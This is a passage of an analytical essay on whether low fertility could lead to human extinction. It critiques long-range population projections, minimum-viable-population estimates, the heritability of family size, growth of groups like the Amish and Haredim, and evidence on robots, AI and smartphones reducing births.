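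The lowest fertility rate in that exercise was 1.85, which was higher than Europe's had been for decades. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013) tried a much wider range in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*. Their lowest rate, 0.75, was close to what some large Chinese cities had recorded. The table gives their results if life expectancy rises to 100.

| Long-run TFR | Population in 2100 | Population in 2200 | Population in 2300 |
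|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.6 billion | 150 million | under 5 million |
| 1.00 | 4.5 billion | 460 million | 40 million |
| 1.25 | 5.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 200 million |
| 1.50 | 6.9 billion | 2.7 billion | 870 million |
| 1.75 | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 2.00 | 10.4 billion | 10.9 billion | 10.2 billion |

None of these scenarios reaches extinction by 2300. They also start the decline early, because Basten and colleagues assumed that low-fertility regions would reach the long-run rate by 2030 and all other regions by 2050. African women still average about four children, so the lower rows are now close to impossible on that schedule.

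In *Long-term population projections*, Dean Spears and his colleagues start the decline later. They follow the UN's central projection until 2100, then move each country's fertility towards a common long-run rate, changing it by 3 percent every five years. If the long-run rate is 1.2, the world still has a billion people in 2340. Basten and colleagues project close to a billion in 2200, even with a slightly higher long-run rate of 1.25. Much of the gap comes from timing, since a fall from 1.8 to 1.2 at Spears's pace takes about 70 years and doesn't begin until 2100.

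Spears and his colleagues also counted births. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If the world settles at a fertility rate common today and never recovers, they expect only about 26 billion more, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. The total is finite because each generation is a fixed fraction of the last. After a generation of size G, all later generations together add up to:

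G × R / (1 − R)

If R is 0.8, that is four times G, however many centuries the decline lasts.

These figures assume that fertility never recovers. A return to replacement fertility would end the decline, but it wouldn't restore the earlier population. In *Long-term population projections*, a recovery that begins in 2125 leaves a permanent population of about 8 billion. One that begins in 2175 could leave only 2 to 4 billion if fertility had fallen very low first.

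The same article cites an estimate by the statisticians Raftery and Ševčíková that global fertility has a 90 percent chance of being below replacement in 2250, and the same chance in 2300. That is a strong forecast to base on such a short record. Even then, extinction at an R of 0.7 would require low fertility to continue for well over a thousand years after 2300.

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) projects the population down to the last person. The paper proposes falling birth rates as a reason why we see no alien civilisations. Dougan extends a curve fitted to past fertility rates, which gives a TFR of 1.5 in 2100 and about 1.35 from the 2200s onwards. The population would then fall to 10 million in 2549, 10,000 in 3002 and one in 3607. In a more extreme case, with a TFR of 0.6, it would reach 10,000 in 2434 and one in 2647.

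These dates come from the same formula as the table above, so they are less certain than their precision suggests. At a TFR of 1.35, the population falls tenfold every 151 years, and at 0.6, every 54 years. Both figures match generations of about 29 years. The model's only information about life in the year 3000 is the assumption that women will still be having 1.35 children.

Dougan is also careless with details. The text gives a population of about 10 million by 2500, but in the table it doesn't fall that low until 2549. Dougan argues that the population will probably peak in the 2060s but uses a model in which it peaks in 2084. In the abstract, Dougan predicts collapse in less than 500 years, but the population in the main scenario takes nearly a thousand to reach what Dougan treats as the extinction threshold. Dougan also writes that the world's TFR has fallen by 15 percent a year since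 2016, which would have brought it below 1 by 2023, when Dougan's own figure is 2.2. These inconsistencies don't affect the formula, but they are a reason to quote the dates only as rough illustrations.

### Extinction by 2394?

*Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) gives the earliest date. It projects that humanity could die out by 2394, more than a thousand years earlier than in Dougan's main scenario.

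Swanson and Tayman's method needs only two counts of the world's population by age, from 2019 and 2024. They compare the counts to find what share of each age group survived the five years, and apply the same survival rates to every later period. For births, they use the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, which fell from 0.197 to 0.183 between the two counts, a drop of 7.5 percent. They assume that it will drop by another 7.5 percent every five years until no people are left.

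Suppose the total fertility rate starts at 2.25 and falls by the same percentage each year. It would be about 1.0 in 2074 and a little under 0.5 in 2124, well below South Korea's today. By 2224 it would be 0.1, or one child for every ten women. In Dougan's scenarios the population shrinks by the same percentage every generation, but here the percentage grows. The population falls by 63 percent between 2074 and 2124, by 87 percent in the next fifty years and by 95 percent in the fifty after that.

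With Swanson and Tayman's survival rates, a population exactly replaces itself when the child–adult ratio is about 0.172. The ratio in 2024 was 0.183, and if it stayed there, their method would project slow growth and no extinction. The 2394 date therefore depends entirely on extending a single five-year change for 370 years, and those five years included the COVID-19 pandemic.

Even a very low floor under fertility would also delay extinction considerably. In Dougan's extreme case, fertility stops falling at 0.6, and the last person dies about 250 years later than in Swanson and Tayman's projection. Nobody knows where the floor is, or whether it is the same in every society. But a projection in which women almost entirely stop having children and nobody responds needs some explanation of why this would happen, and a trend measured over five years doesn't provide one.

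Swanson and Tayman's other, more useful scenario assumes that all births stopped in 2024 and that nobody lives past 110. The population falls to 6.5 billion in 2044, 4.5 billion in 2064 and 2.3 billion in 2084. By 2104 fewer than half a billion people remain, all of them elderly, and by 2134 nobody is left.

Unless death rates rose, humanity would take at least about 110 years to die out through a lack of births alone. This holds even if everyone agreed to have no more children and hand over to machines, or if machines sterilised everybody at once. Swanson and Tayman suggest that humanity might effectively end sooner, around 2089, when the youngest people alive would be 65 and nobody would be left to look after them. That is plausible if care depends on human workers, but there would be no reason to expect an early end if machines could grow food and nurse the old.

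### How small is too small?

Even a fast population decline would leave many people alive for a long time. In Swanson and Tayman's main projection, the world has 2.8 billion people in 2124, more than it had in 1950. Assuming fertility as low as in the lowest-fertility Chinese cities, Basten and colleagues project 150 million people in 2200, about two-thirds of the number alive at the time of Christ.

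*Perpetually Declining Population?*, a sceptical blog post, disputes an argument that annual births could fall below 10 million within 300 to 600 years, leaving about 560 million people, and that a minor disaster could then kill everyone left. The post's main objection is that evolution would favour higher fertility long before births fell that far. Separately, a population of 560 million isn't alarming by historical standards. The world had fewer people in 1500, with far worse medicine, and no minor disaster came close to killing them all.

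The danger from small numbers begins at a much lower population. Biologists call the smallest population likely to survive chance events and inbreeding over a stated period the minimum viable population. Its size affects the timetable because much of the calculated time comes after the population is already small. At an R of 0.7, the formula gives 970 years for the population to fall from 10 billion to 10,000, and another 645 years, or 40 percent of the total, for it to fall from 10,000 to one.

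Estimates of the minimum differ widely, even for close relatives of modern humans. *Living on the edge*, which used 10,000 simulations to study why the Neanderthals died out, treated a fall below 5,000 as a point of no return and counted the population as extinct. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, another study of Neanderthals, simulated populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 people. When the harm from inbreeding was in the range found in modern humans, almost the only populations at risk were those that started with 50.

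The results aren't strictly comparable, because the first adopted a cutoff, while the second looked at inbreeding separately from other dangers. Still, the second gives good reason to doubt that 5,000 people would die out just because there were so few of them. At an R of 0.7, a population would take about 320 years to fall from 5,000 to 50.

Small populations face other problems besides inbreeding. Under an Allee effect, individuals do worse as their numbers fall, for instance because mates are harder to find. If the effect is strong enough, a population that falls below a certain threshold shrinks until it disappears. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* examines how chance and deliberate intervention affect populations near that threshold. For people, the equivalent might be a community too small to keep a hospital open or train a midwife.

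Harmful mutations are more likely to become permanent in small populations, according to *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations*. They reduce survival or fertility, which shrinks the population further and makes it more vulnerable to bad luck. The palaeontologist Henry Gee thinks humans already have too little genetic variation. Scientific American's *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct* lists that among the causes of a coming collapse, along with habitat degradation and declining fertility. Even so, Swanson and Tayman report that Gee's deadline for extinction is 10,000 years.

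Luck also affects how many children people have, but it averages out in a large population. Suppose each woman has a random number of children, with an average of 1.4. Chance would typically change the total number of births by less than 0.1% among a million women, but by almost 20% among 20 women. In a group that small, a generation might also consist entirely of boys.

*Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) models the descendants of a single couple. The number of children varies at random in each generation, each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and the line ends when a generation lacks one sex. In this model, a line is certain to die out unless women average more than about 2.7 children.

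Cuaresma and colleagues note that extinction isn't an immediate issue for countries, because their populations are large, so 2.7 is not a new replacement level for them. Their simulations also fit poorly with the word "certain", because six of 100 lines kept growing with an average of 2.1 children, while the other 94 died out within 20 generations. In a country whose families behaved like this, most family lines would die out, but the few that grew would replace them.

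Random variation in family size would affect the extinction date far less than a change in average fertility would. If average fertility stayed at an R of 0.7, this variation would bring the expected extinction forward by only a generation or two out of about 65.

The average is also unlikely to stay the same. Spears and his colleagues say that their kind of model was never designed to describe a very small population. It takes an average from billions of people living in cities, with careers and pensions, and applies it to a few thousand survivors whose lives would have almost nothing in common with theirs. Those survivors might do worse than the formula implies if they lost modern medicine and their death rates rose. They might also have more children. Dougan says a shrinking population could make life worse, so that people give up less by having children and fertility rises again. He finds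 no evidence for this, but no modern society has shrunk nearly far enough to provide any.

It wouldn't take much to reverse the decline at that stage. If 10,000 people began raising three children per couple to adulthood, their descendants would number a million in less than 300 years. For the formula to hold to the end, dozens of generations would have to watch their communities disappear without making any lasting change. This makes the last several centuries of the calculation much less believable than the first few.

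### What if people lived much longer?

Longer lives would delay extinction only modestly. Most of the years that medicine could still add come after people have finished having children, so they increase the number of people alive without increasing the size of the next generation. With a total fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, Basten and colleagues project 2.3 billion people in 2200 if life expectancy reaches 90, and 2.9 billion if it reaches 120. Raising the fertility rate from 1.5 to 1.75 has a much larger effect, roughly doubling the population in 2200 if life expectancy is 100.

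Over a few decades, lowering death rates can preserve more of a population than raising birth rates. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares how many people each country would have by 2050 if it matched Japan's death rates or if it returned at once to replacement fertility. In at least 28 countries and territories, the lower death rates preserve more of the population. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the UN expects 5.5 million in 2050. With Japan's death rates it would have 6.3 million, and with replacement fertility 5.9 million. Preventing a death adds to the population immediately, while an extra birth has its full effect only after that child has grown up and had children.

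Ending ageing altogether would change the result completely. Suppose that nobody died and R was 0.5. A generation of size G would have G/2 children, G/4 grandchildren and so on. Since everyone stayed alive, the population would be the sum of all the generations:

G + G/2 + G/4 + G/8 + … = 2G

Suppose nobody died, and each generation was R times the size of the one before, starting with G people. For any R below 1, the population would level off at G/(1 − R), which is 2G when R is 0.5 and about 3.3G when R is 0.7. Births would still dwindle toward zero, but the population would never shrink. *Long-term population projections* estimates that there will be 26 billion future births. If nobody died from now on and women kept having children at the usual ages, the population would therefore level off at about 34 billion.

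Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who study the demography of ageing, found a similar limit using data for Sweden. In their radical life-extension scenario, Sweden's population grew by at most 22 percent in the century after 2005. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), they explain that when women average fewer than two children, growth slows and the population approaches an upper limit.

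People who didn't age would still die of accidents, infections and violence. How long they lived would depend on the hazard rate for death. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate for death were one in 1,000 at every age, which is somewhat above the present figure for people in their twenties, the average lifespan would be 1,000 years. Even if nobody had another child, a population of 10 billion would take about 700 years to halve and about 23,000 years to shrink to one person.

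A treatment that ended ageing might also let women have children for much longer. Today's fertility rates would then be a poor guide to lifetime family size. A woman who had one child every two centuries would have a very low yearly birth rate by present standards, but she would have five children over a lifespan of 1,000 years.

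## Could high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

The strongest demographic argument against predicting extinction through falling birth rates is that people who want large families leave more descendants. If their children also want large families, such people make up a larger share of the population each generation, and average fertility should eventually rise. Calculations that apply one average fertility rate to everybody for centuries omit this effect.

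Suppose half of all couples have one child, the other half have three, and all children grow up to have as many children as their parents did. The average is two, slightly below replacement. But three-quarters of the children come from the larger families, so the next generation averages 2.5 and the one after that 2.8. The population soon grows quickly, even though family size stays the same within each group.

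Real children copy their parents much less faithfully, and large families have been getting smaller. Researchers who model the process disagree mainly about how much these two facts matter.

### Inherited family size

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, Collins and Page (2018) added genetic inheritance to the UN's forecasting method. The heritability of a trait is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences in their genes. Studies of twins and families in countries that have been through the demographic transition mostly put the heritability of family size between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

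They then apply an equation that animal breeders use to predict how a herd will change:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the families that children grow up in. θ is larger than f because this average counts each family once for every child in it. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. Under that distribution, θ is always f + 1, so their model adds 0.3 children per woman every generation in any country that has completed the transition, whether its fertility starts at 1.8 or 0.8.

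This raises the world's projected TFR in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21, and Europe's from 1.83 to 2.46. World population reaches 12.4 billion and is still growing, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's method at the time.

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Collins and Page, points out that their model implies rising fertility in developed countries over the past half century, when it mostly fell. Geruso and Spears likewise found no rebound where cohort fertility had become low. Either inheritance has a weaker effect than Collins and Page assume, or something else has been pushing births down faster than inheritance raises them.

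In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) measured the effect directly in surveys from 40 developing countries. He compared women's average fertility with what it would have been if large and small families had contributed equally to the next generation. Where fertility was already fairly low, the extra weight of large families raised the average by about 4 percent. At two children per woman, that is 0.08 of a child, roughly a quarter of what Collins and Page assume.

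The effect may be larger in richer countries, but it isn't constant there either. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic background, the link between parents' and children's family size was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

Even a 4 percent effect would prevent extinction if it accumulated. Starting from 1.5 children per woman, fertility would return to 2.1 in about nine generations, or 260 years. By then each generation would be about a fifth of its original size, so a world of 10 billion people would have shrunk to roughly 2 billion. With Collins and Page's figure, the recovery would take two generations. Both calculations assume that nothing else lowers fertility in the meantime, and that assumption matters more than the choice between 0.08 and 0.3.

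Vogl also found that high fertility doesn't always persist in the same families. Early in the transition, women with many siblings often had fewer children than other women, because the most fertile family lines were the first to switch to small families.

### When can low fertility last?

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, treat small families as the result of lifestyles people copy from one another. In both versions of their model, which Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, people inherit preferences from their parents but can copy lifestyles from anyone. At the start, 80 percent of the population would prefer a lifestyle that leads to few children.

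In the version with a single new lifestyle, the lifestyle spreads quickly among the 80 percent of people inclined towards it, and fertility falls. The other 20 percent go on having large families and pass on their preferences. Their descendants eventually make up most of the population, and fertility recovers.

In the other version, new lifestyles keep appearing and people have several preferences that affect family size. Someone who wasn't drawn to a long education might still give up a third child for a demanding career, or for some pastime that doesn't exist yet. Each new lifestyle attracts some people whom the earlier ones didn't, so low fertility can persist as long as new lifestyles keep appearing.

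Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast assumes no such novelties, and that robotics, artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality might change the result. They reasonably reply that the families growing today have kept having children despite contraception, careers for women and very low child mortality, so a new lifestyle would have to differ from those to have much effect on these families.

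Robin Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the decline. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that people expect selection to do this now when it didn't reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the two researchers who made the heritability forecast replied that the question was fair, but that anyone predicting a long decline has to explain how culture keeps overcoming an inherited effect that builds up over time. The stream of new lifestyles that Kolk and his colleagues describe is one such explanation. Ancient population figures are too rough to settle the matter.

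Arenberg and colleagues show that low fertility can last even without new lifestyles. They divide people into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type, and count only women. If nobody switches from low to high, the whole population eventually shrinks whenever:

daughters per high-fertility woman × share of them who stay high-fertility < 1

To reverse the decline, a high-fertility group must both have more children than replacement requires and keep enough of them in the group. In one example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom grow up to be high-fertility themselves. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. The population shrinks even though mothers' and daughters' family sizes are strongly correlated.

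The population in this example shrinks by only a little over 1 percent per generation, and it would grow if 82 percent of the high-fertility daughters stayed instead of 80 percent. The example proves that inheritance doesn't guarantee recovery, but not that recovery is unlikely, since some real groups have far more than 1.2 daughters per woman.

Their evidence about actual families is more worrying. They looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 had fallen in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and fertility fell in every group. American women who attended religious services had more children than those who didn't, but completed family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born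 in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

These are mostly broad categories of people who watch the same television and attend the same schools as everyone else. A small community that deliberately keeps to itself might behave differently.

### Fertile and closed

Hanson argues that groups that are both highly fertile and highly insular will dominate the future population. Large families don't help if the children leave and adopt the family size of the surrounding society. In *Robin Hanson on Declining Fertility Rates*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he said that staying closed to outside influence is probably harder than having many children.

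Hanson interprets many Amish customs this way. The Amish are Christian communities in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy. He thinks they avoid cars and telephones because these bring people into contact with outsiders, but accept engines and other farm machinery that don't. In his view, pacifism keeps young men out of armies, where they would pick up the habits of other young men. Doctors are a problem because they have to train elsewhere and may not come back.

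The models that Colleran reviews give this some support. Ideas about small families spread mainly through teachers, friends and other people outside the family. One model predicts that if their influence is weak enough, a fertility decline driven by changing norms won't happen. In another, contact with neighbouring groups is enough for people to adopt small families earlier than their own community otherwise would have.

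Hanson admits that few such groups have appeared in recent centuries, although many people have tried to found unusual communities. He also worries that governments will stop tolerating them once they become large. The Amish can educate their children differently from everyone else partly because there are so few of them.

### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as adults. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from births.

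According to the College, the population doubles about every 20 years, but its recent figures imply slower growth. The Amish population grew 32 percent in nine years, from about 318,390 in 2017, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. At the latest annual increase, 10,245 people, doubling would take 28 years, but one year's estimate could easily be off, so this increase is weak evidence of a slowdown. The Amish have still grown quickly for generations in one of the world's richest countries.

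Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are a larger test case. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million in Israel. They put annual growth at 3.45 percent after accounting for people who join and leave, a rate that would double the population in about 20 years. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put the population at 1.45 million and its growth at 4.2 percent. The estimates differ largely because the researchers use different criteria for who is Haredi.

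Both reports find that Haredi fertility has fallen. Cahaner and Malach give 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. Regev and Miletzky put the current figure at 6.2, the lowest in 40 years. They link the decline to the cost of living and to more women working in demanding jobs. The share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married has also fallen, from 46 percent in 2014 to just over a third.

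If Haredi fertility kept falling by one child every 18 years, growth would stop in about 75 years, allowing for the 13.5 percent of young Haredim who leave the community. Extending this trend is as risky as extending the trend for the whole world. But for Haredim to repopulate the world, their fertility would have to stay high for much longer than 75 years, and it has not yet held steady for 20 years.

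The demography chapter of the Taub Center's *State of the Nation Report 2025* forecasts a faster fall, to an average of 4.3 children per Haredi woman by the end of the 2030s, based on births to women now in their twenties. Some of the apparent fall may come from later marriage, in which case these women could have more children in their thirties than the forecast implies. Even at 4.3 children, with 13.5 percent leaving, the Haredi population would double about every 28 years.

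Less closed groups in Israel are much nearer to replacement. The Taub Center expects religious Jewish women who aren't Haredi to average about 2.3 children, religious Arab women 2.7 and secular Jewish women 1.7. This fits Hanson's view that religion without insularity gives only limited protection.

Haredi insularity is weakening, at least by one measure. Cahaner and Malach report that 69 percent of Haredi adults use the internet, up from 28 percent in 2008. The Israel Democracy Institute found that leaving was becoming more common among people born between 1993 and 1997, who were ten times as likely to leave as outsiders were to join. It estimated that around 3,000 people leave each year, which is small beside the group's annual growth of more than 40,000. Haredim have become much more exposed to the outside world but still have more than six children per woman. Their fertility has so far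 held up better than a strict reading of Hanson's theory would predict, although the effects of exposure may take longer to appear.

Their growth also depends on the society around them. Only 54 percent of Haredi men have jobs, and Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. Israel can support this while the Haredim are 14 percent of the population, but it couldn't if they were the majority. Their exemption from military service has already caused a bitter political dispute. A group that became a majority would have to provide its own soldiers, engineers and tax revenue, and might have to give up some of its isolation to do so.

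### When would such a group outnumber everyone else?

Suppose a group of 400,000 people, about the size of the Amish, doubles every 20 years. The rest of the world starts at 10 billion and shrinks by a third every 30 years. After t years the two are equal when:

400,000 × 2^(t/20) = 10,000,000,000 × (2/3)^(t/30)

Taking logarithms gives t = 210 years, when the group and everyone else each number about 580 million. The total population reaches its lowest point, a little over a billion, about 20 years earlier, when the group's growth begins to outweigh everyone else's decline.

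Shrinking by a third every 30 years corresponds to a TFR of about 1.4, which is lower than the main forecasts for 2100. With a TFR of 1.6, the two populations would cross after about 230 years, at 1.2 billion each. The decline also won't start immediately. If the rest of the world stayed at 10 billion for 60 years before shrinking, the crossing would be delayed by only 17 years, because the group would keep growing in the meantime.

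The result is much more sensitive to the group's own growth rate. If the group doubled every 28 years, as last year's Amish figures suggest, the two populations would become equal after about 265 years, at 280 million each. For the group to double every 20 years with 25-year generations, couples would need to raise an average of about 5.6 children to adulthood, and 85 percent of those children would need to stay in the group. The table shows how large the group would be after 210 years with different family sizes and shares of children staying.

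| Children per couple | Share who stay | Time to double | Size after 210 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 85% | 20 years | 580 million |
| 5.6 | 70% | 26 years | 110 million |
| 5.6 | 50% | 52 years | 7 million |
| 4.0 | 85% | 33 years | 35 million |
| 3.0 | 85% | 71 years | 3 million |
| 3.0 | 70% | 355 years | 600,000 |
| 2.3 | 85% | never | 330,000 |

If fertility falls from 5.6 children per couple to 4, the group will be about 17 times smaller after 210 years than if it had stayed at 5.6, even though four children is a large family by modern standards. If 85 percent of children stay in the group, it stops growing when fertility falls to about 2.35 children per couple.

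People who leave the group also have children in the outside world. If half of each generation left, the leavers and their descendants would end up about twice as numerous as the group, so the group would never outnumber everyone else. Humanity would still survive, because the group would keep growing and supplying people to the world outside. Preventing extinction therefore requires much less than outnumbering everyone else. One group has to keep averaging slightly more than two children per couple, after losses, for as long as the decline lasts elsewhere.

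No single group has to manage this for the whole period, either. If Amish fertility collapsed in 2150, another high-fertility community could grow instead, and a world with a shrinking population would have plenty of cheap land for it. Falling births would cause extinction only if every such group failed, including any founded later. Extinction through an independent decline in births is therefore unlikely, though a fall to a few hundred million people, or fewer, is quite possible.

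Selection would also offer some protection if machines caused the decline, because a community that keeps out cars and telephones would probably keep out artificial companions too. But selection wouldn't protect against machines that sterilised everyone, since even people who wanted large families couldn't have children.

The survivors might have little in common with most people alive today. They would descend from those who best resisted the wider culture, and many might be devout, rural and wary of schools and technology. Groups can change as they grow, so today's Amish aren't a reliable guide to their descendants in 2240. Even on favourable assumptions, the crossing is about two centuries away, and machines would keep developing in the meantime. If the growing communities stayed closed, nearly everyone able to build or supervise those machines would belong to the shrinking population.

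## Would advanced AI lower or raise birth rates?

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, forecasts that AI could shrink the world's population to 100 million by 2300 or 2380. According to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), he expects computers and robots to do nearly everything people now do at work. He thinks people will then be reluctant to have children who are destined to be unemployed.

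Very little supports the number. Kak attributes it to unnamed demographers and gives no model. His examples of decline are Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, whose low fertility predates capable AI. He says these trends are very hard to reverse, but that he isn't claiming they will continue.

The world's population could fall to 100 million by 2300 even without AI. In projections by Basten and colleagues, this happens if fertility settles between 1.0 and 1.25 children per woman, which is higher than the current rate in South Korea or Singapore. The gap between Kak's two dates, 2300 and 2380, also matters, because a population shrinking at that pace would lose about four-fifths of its people in between.

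His mechanism deserves more attention than his number. Machines have already taken many people's jobs, and economists have measured what happened to births afterwards.

### Lost jobs

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, studied industrial robots in 741 local labour markets in the United States between 2005 and 2016. Simply comparing places with many and few robots could mislead, because a local boom might both bring in robots and encourage people to have children. They therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly robots had spread through the same industries in Europe.

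Robots hurt men's jobs and earnings more than women's. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (about 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers), the income gap between men and women was 4.2 percent smaller. Divorce was 9 percent more common and cohabitation 10 percent more common. Births to married women fell by 12 percent and births to unmarried women rose by 15 percent, but overall fertility didn't change.

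Anelli and his colleagues think the robots made men less attractive as husbands. A woman whose earnings have held up has less to gain by marrying a man who has lost his factory job. Many women in these areas still had children, but outside marriage. According to *Watch Out*, CESifo's summary of the research, births within marriage fell mainly among people aged 30 to 50, while births outside marriage rose more among people under 30.

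Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that in some earlier industrial declines, births to teenagers rose while other births fell. Teenage births have since dropped so sharply that she considers a similar offset less likely in the next wave of automation. If people who lose their jobs to AI marry less and don't have children outside marriage either, total births would fall.

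Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, studied regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK. They hypothesized that robots would reduce births most where manufacturing had employed many people, especially men, since highly educated service workers often benefit from automation. Unemployment did not rise with the number of robots in any of the six countries. Adserà, who cites this research, describes the effects of automation on fertility as ambiguous, varying with people's education and how many children they already have.

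Unemployment figures may miss some of the harm. After a recession, many couples have the children they had put off, but robots that replace workers remain when the economy recovers. Matysiak and her colleagues describe research on the United States in which births kept falling after the 2007–2009 recession, even as unemployment fell steeply. One explanation is that displaced workers had found worse jobs. That may be right, but if robots were a large part of the reason, births should have fallen most in the places with the most robots, and Anelli and his colleagues found no such pattern.

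Neither study can rule out the mechanism Kak proposes, because both compare regions. That method shows whether births fall more where there are more robots, but it can't detect the effect of a fear that spreads evenly across a country. People who live far from any car factory can also worry that their children will never find work. In a Norwegian survey that Matysiak and her colleagues cite, around 40 percent of workers feared that a machine would replace them.

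Industrial robots mostly replaced men in factories, whereas Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund report that found women and more educated people more likely to hold jobs highly exposed to AI. Many of those workers may benefit, because AI can make them more productive. The effect on births would probably depend on whose jobs disappeared. Fertility usually falls more when men's prospects worsen than when women's do, and some women have treated unemployment as a good time to have a child, although this no longer seems to happen in Nordic or southern Europe. The robot studies therefore give good reason to doubt that automation inevitably causes births to collapse, but we can't use them to predict AI's effect.

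### What smartphones did to births

Machines could also lower birth rates by taking up time people would otherwise spend meeting each other. The strongest evidence for this comes from the iPhone. From June 2007 until February 2011, Apple sold it in the United States only through AT&T, so people in counties without AT&T mobile broadband had little reason to buy one. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) treated this monopoly as a natural experiment, in which circumstances people don't control sort them into groups much as a researcher would.

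Researchers compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90 percent of residents with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 percent. McPhillips's *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged* gives the unadjusted figures. Between 2007 and 2011, births per woman aged 15 to 19 fell by about 26 percent in the high-coverage counties and 14 percent in the low-coverage ones. Among women in their twenties, births per woman fell by 15 and 10 percent, respectively.

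The two groups of counties differed in many other ways, so Myers and Hooper used two statistical methods to adjust the comparison. One gave more weight to poorly covered counties that resembled the well-covered ones in characteristics such as race and urbanisation, and the other to those whose birth rates had followed a similar path before the iPhone appeared. After these adjustments, they estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0 percent at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6 percent at ages 20 to 24, with smaller reductions among older women.

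Scaled up to the whole country, the iPhone's effect would explain 33–52 percent of the fall in births per woman of childbearing age from 2007 to 2011. That range doesn't apply to the much longer American decline or to the global one.

Myers and Hooper also checked whether good mobile coverage of any kind was linked to fewer births. Verizon and Sprint had strong networks but no iPhone, and their coverage had no effect on births in the years before they sold smartphones. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), one of the two economists' own account of the research, adds that births in those companies' areas began to fall once they started selling smartphones.

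Critics object mainly that the counties weren't comparable and that the effect is too large to believe. Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, notes that AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. In the well-covered counties, 66 percent of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28 percent in the others, and the typical household earned about $74,000, compared with $56,300. The iPhone also went on sale six months before the worst American recession since the Second World War, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. If the recession reduced births more in richer, more urban counties, the comparison could wrongly attribute that drop to the phone.

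The adjustments were meant to deal with this, but few of the poorly covered counties looked much like the well-covered ones. The first method weights the 1,399 comparison counties so unevenly that they carry only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones (Sex, Drugs and Economics, *My take on that iPhone fertility paper*, 2026). Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts how many people lost their homes. If it does, the recession probably caused at least part of the result.

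Few people had an iPhone at the time. Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026) puts ownership at 1.6 percent of American adults in 2008 and 5.5 percent in 2010. Among adults aged 20 to 24, it was only 12–13 percent in 2011. If phones affected only their owners, and an eighth of women in that age group had one, births among owners would have had to fall by between a quarter and a half to produce the estimated effect. Ownership was presumably higher where coverage was good, but lower in the earlier years.

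Myers and Hooper reply that phones affect people who don't own one. If half a group of friends stay home with their phones, there is no party, and the other half don't meet anyone either. This is plausible for the phones of 2026, but much less so for those of 2008. The App Store opened in July 2008, early networks were too slow for much video, and Instagram launched four months before AT&T's monopoly ended. Sarah Hayford, a sociologist whom McPhillips interviewed, thinks better access to long-acting contraception explains the fall in teenage births more directly.

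Another study, by Hernan Moscoso Boedo and Nathan Hudson, reached a similar conclusion by comparing smartphone use with teenage fertility in 128 countries. It found that births fell faster once smartphones became common, in places as different as Iran, Chile and Turkey. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why are birthrates down?* (2026) quotes the economist Theodore Joyce, who doubts both studies because American teenage births have been falling since the 1990s. Smartphones probably did reduce births somewhat, given the Verizon and Sprint comparisons and the international pattern, but the claim that the iPhone caused a third to a half of the American decline by 2011 is implausible because so few people owned one.

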